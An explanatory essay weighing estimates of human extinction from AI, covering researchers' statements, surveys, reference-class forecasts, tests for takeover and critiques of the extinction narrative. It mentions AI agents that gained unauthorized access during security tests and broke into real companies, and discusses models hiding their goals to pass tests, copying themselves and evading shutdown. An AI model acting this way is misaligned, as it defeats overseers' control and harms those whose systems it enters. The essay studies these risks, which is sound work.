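On September 8, 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", Tom's Hardware reported. In another post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

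Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In his post, which Marcus reproduces in full, Hubinger adds that Anthropic is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

The next day, the BBC program *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about the estimate. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that he called the figure "not unreasonable". But he also said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, though he thought 1% would be a silly one, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). Axios reports that in August he had told CNN the chance was 10% to 20%, but also that anyone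 who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

Other researchers' estimates are hard to compare. Klainerman notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. People might survive a loss of control, however.

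### What a 10% chance means

These numbers are personal probabilities, which measure how strongly somebody believes something. They can't be calculated from past cases, as a crash rate can, because humanity has never gone extinct. A personal probability of 10% is like the risk of drawing one ball at random from an urn of ten red balls and ninety white ones, if everybody dies when the ball is red. Hubinger's estimate implies that the next decade of AI is at least as dangerous as that draw. Someone who would much rather face the decade of AI than the draw has a personal probability below 10%, even if they state a higher one in public.

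In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) calls estimates of the probability of extinction "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that they rest on the reputation of whoever makes them, unlike rain forecasts, which rest on physics and long records. Shendruk cites Narayanan and Kapoor, who likewise say that forecasters have no special evidence or models that make their guesses about extinction better than anyone else's.

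The criticism is right about where the numbers come from. We can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain, but nobody can check extinction forecasts this way. We can only check how well the same people forecast other things, and the results are not encouraging. Shendruk quotes the largest survey of AI researchers, and according to the survey's own report, there are signs that these researchers are not accurate forecasters.

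But a rough number is more useful than a word such as "could", which covers both Hubinger's estimate and one a thousand times smaller. Numbers also expose disagreements. Carlsmith's six premises, for example, let a critic point to the step where his estimate looks wrong.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that Hinton's figure is based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied in an interview with The Guardian, relayed in DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*, that he gave a number to show that the danger is serious. You would not get into a car if somebody told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over. The comparison assumes that the figure is roughly right, which Huang disputes. But the exact figure matters less for some decisions than for others. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, argues that the more disastrous a possible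 failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Someone who thinks the risk is somewhere between 1% and 20% has good reason to support modest precautions at either end of that range. Their support for a drastic one, such as a ten-year halt to AI research, could depend on which end is closer to the truth.

### What surveys and tournaments found

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly severe and permanent way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

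A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people, including superforecasters, AI specialists and experts on existential risk, estimated threats to humanity. Its question was narrower, covering only extinction by 2100. Shendruk reports that answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
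| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Experts on existential risk, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same as the 2023 question | 40–60% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Same as the 2023 question | 10% |

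The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so its answers are weak evidence of what other people think. Answers also depend on a question's wording. In the 2023 survey, another group of researchers gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This was higher than the median for the broader question, even though one cause of such a disaster can't be more likely than all the possible AI causes together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that describing a cause makes the outcome seem more likely.

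The language models' estimates varied much less than people's do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of the estimates ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%, even though the models came from 33 developers. The researchers warn that the estimates are not independent, because the models were probably trained on much of the same text, including the published surveys.

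Averaging forecasts reduces the errors that people make independently, so Shendruk goes a little too far in arguing that combining baseless numbers produces a single baseless number. But averaging does not reduce the errors people share, and AI safety researchers have often read the same essays and worked for the same few companies. So if Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei all give figures of 10% or more, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The superforecasters were probably less exposed to those essays, but most of them also knew less about AI.

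These surveys are also several years old, and researchers may have become more worried since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That result doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, since someone could want a slowdown for other reasons, such as cyberattacks.

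### Why comparisons give different answers

Good forecasters often begin by asking how often an outcome happened in a group of similar past events, called a reference class. To estimate the chance that a new restaurant will close within a year, they would look up what share of new restaurants do, then adjust for what they know about this one.

People disagree about what superhuman AI resembles. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* tries several reference classes and gets very different results. These are some of the weighted averages for a fifty-year period.

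| Reference class | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out because of it | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everybody | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

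The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. Superhuman AI would resemble humans in being more intelligent than other species, but it would also be an invention and a product, which people would presumably test before releasing. The asteroid comparison is less reassuring than it seems because asteroids, unlike a superhuman AI, can't make plans.

Even within one reference class, the estimate depends on choices that the data can't settle. No invention has caused human extinction, but a short record without a disaster doesn't show that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard formula that starts from an assumed risk and lowers it with each harmless invention. After *n* harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). Counting seven threatening inventions in history gives about 6%, while counting 81 gives about 0.6%. The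 result can change tenfold depending on whether inventions such as dynamite and the printing press are counted.

Freitas-Groff combines all the reference classes and puts the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The same method suggests that AI would control, on average, between 16% and 26% of the resources now available to humans. That is an expected share rather than a chance of takeover, and AI could control a quarter of the economy while still doing what people want. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and a starting point that people should adjust.

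We can't tell from such a wide range whether Hubinger's 10% is too high, but the range is more useful against people who are nearly certain. Most of the reference classes don't support a probability of doom above 50%, so anyone who claims 95% needs strong arguments about AI in particular. Claiming that the risk is practically zero also requires a reason to ignore the reference classes that suggest a higher one.

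### Can anyone test the claim?

The argument for takeover depends on claims about how AI systems behave and how people respond. Evidence can make those claims more or less likely, even though nobody can run the decisive experiment of building a misaligned superintelligence and seeing whether it takes over.

| Question | Would make takeover more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents seek power they don't need? | Agents keep collecting money or access after finishing a task | Agents with open-ended goals, such as raising profits, run for years without doing so |
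| Can agents hide their goals? | Agents behave worse when they think nobody is watching | Inspection tools reliably find goals that testers have secretly planted |
| Can AI survive without its owners? | An AI copies itself to other computers, pays for them and evades removal | Such attempts keep failing as models improve |
| Does AI speed up its own progress? | Each generation arrives sooner than the last | Progress slows even though AI does most of the research |
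| Do people react in time? | Companies keep using a system despite clear warnings | Companies withdraw dangerous systems quickly, even at a large cost |

Some of this evidence is starting to appear. In the break-ins during security tests, agents gained access without permission, though only to finish a task. Hinton told The Guardian that until a few years ago, people had regarded groups of AI agents going out of control as pure fantasy. His is a fair point against anyone who said it could never happen. But someone who expected AI agents to be merely careless would also have predicted the break-ins, so they give little reason to favor the fear of takeover over that view.

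People on both sides have accepted tests of this kind, but they do not expect them to settle much. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, who spent weeks discussing their disagreement. They looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would change their minds. The best one they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. After the discussions, the median estimated probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the skeptics.

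Critics have good reason to suspect that proponents would explain away reassuring results, because proponents can take bad behavior as proof of danger and dismiss good behavior as possible pretense. This reasoning can be legitimate, but it limits what proponents can claim. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, that safe models pass a test 95% of the time, and that dangerous ones pass 80% of the time by hiding their intentions. The chance that the model is dangerous rises to 50% if it fails, but falls only to about 17% if it passes. Good behavior is therefore weak evidence of safety, but anyone who becomes more worried after a failure should become at least slightly less worried after a pass.

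Repeating the test may not help much, since a dangerous model that passes once can probably pass again. Better inspection tools would help more, because they would make it harder for such a model to pass.

Predictions with deadlines are also tests, but some are much better than others. Three years without regulation, a slowdown or a catastrophe would favor a 1% estimate over Williams's 70% by more than three to one. Ten years without a catastrophe would favor a 1% estimate over Hubinger's 10% by only 1.1 to one, because a 10% estimate already implies a 90% chance of no catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate is therefore almost impossible to refute by waiting, and nobody would be left to check it if the disaster happened.

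### Whether the story serves the industry

Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. On this view, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand, and the claim that these inventions could end the world makes the men seem even more brilliant. If people also regard technical progress as inevitable, nobody asks whether the companies should be doing this at all. Ball therefore thinks critics should challenge this framing rather than argue about probabilities, and is dismayed that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

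Marcus accepts that many people at the companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, but thinks a decade of talking about it has made the companies richer and more powerful. He writes that whenever somebody warns of extinction, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He also complains that the safety research these people have paid for has not solved the central problem.

Warnings that AI might destroy the world could plausibly attract investors, because a technology that powerful sounds like one that could also make a great deal of money. The warnings didn't frighten investors away. Anthropic went public ten weeks after Coxon resigned, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. But this doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk causes investment in AI, and suggest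 that the success of ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry.

The industry can also gain from playing down AI's dangers, not only from exaggerating them. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, dismisses Hinton's estimate. Coxon gave up a job to criticize two AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Their support is hard to explain as marketing, although signing a request for tools is much easier than slowing down, and large companies might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

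Ball's and Marcus's arguments give us reason to discount a number supported only by the speaker's job title. Marcus is also right that a researcher who knows how to train a model may know little about wars or governments. But the argument that power helps with almost any goal doesn't depend on anyone's reputation, so critics have to answer it even if the people making it profit from the fear of AI.

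### Whether it distracts from present harm

Shendruk makes the related objection that worrying about extinction may distract people from the harm AI is doing now and from who profits from it. The AI Incident Database has recorded more than 1,600 incidents, including one in which scammers used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* likewise told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

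Swoboda and colleagues divide this objection into four claims. Talk of existential risk is said to attract investment, let technology executives dominate the debate, help companies turn attention to the future, and lead politicians to write laws about future AI instead of today's. They find little support for any of these claims. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what one would expect if the objection were right. They add that some measures, such as closer oversight of AI companies, could reduce both present harms and existential risk.

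They do accept that trade-offs can occur. Removing biased material from training data would help people whom AI treats unfairly today, but would probably do little to prevent a takeover. Their evidence about politics is a handful of examples, and one author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

The evidence about the public is better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI destroying humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, or to read nothing. They then asked how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how much they would matter.

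The doomsday items made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In every group of the last experiment, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the doomsday items thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment.

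Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the experiments measured only opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all ten full-time to biased hiring software and also to dangerous hacking abilities. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can worry about two things at once, but not that institutions have the resources to address both.

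Experts still worry about AI risks other than takeover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, though only 26.8% chose them, followed by the centralization of power and disinformation.

### Whether people are the real danger

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) argues that people who use AI to oppress and kill other people are a much greater danger than AI acting on its own. Franzen expects that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. If it didn't value humanity, Franzen thinks people could fight back with other AI systems on their side.

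People are the more immediate danger, since they already use AI to fight wars and commit fraud, but this doesn't tell us how dangerous AI itself could become. Franzen's main reason for optimism depends on the assumption that intelligence leads to concern for humans, but some intelligent people lack that concern. Other AI systems would protect us better, provided they did not fail in the same way.

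Swoboda and colleagues examine a more general version, the Argument from Human Frailty, according to which AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as greed and carelessness, so we should work on those failings and needn't spend much on studying takeover. They reply that the claim about human failings is either doubtful or trivial. Several teams could each act sensibly and still create a danger together if nobody considered how their discoveries might combine. If we call that a human failing too, then almost every technological disaster involves human failings, and the argument no longer helps us decide what to do. An engineer who wanted to avoid being careless with a powerful AI system would still need to study takeover to learn how such a system could escape control.

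### What the experts disagree about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions tended to form two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expected it to develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

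| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI better than the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% |
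| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |

At least a fifth of the experts must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate those risks. That position is sensible, but it is easy to miss when the most outspoken people put the risk at 0% or 99%.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field suggests that clearer explanations would help, but ignorance may not be the main cause of these experts' skepticism. People who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, just as people who believe in astrology know more about star signs. The sample is also weak, because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and the roughly ten safety researchers who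 did came mostly from a single fellowship program.

Koçak and colleagues compared arguments about existential risk from podcasts. About 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, and another 26% were about what will happen. Only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values; hardly anyone in this debate thinks extinction would be acceptable. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and language models sorted the disagreements, but the result fits Field's.

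In the interviews, optimists often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. Pessimists more often argued that a superintelligence could end up with goals that leave no room for humans. Koçak and colleagues think much of this disagreement depends on whether developers can anticipate how AI will behave. Developers do choose the training data and the rewards, as the optimists say, but Anthropic did not anticipate that its models would break into real companies. Research can narrow the disagreement, but Koçak and colleagues worry that it will get harder to resolve if people start treating their view of AI as part of their identity.
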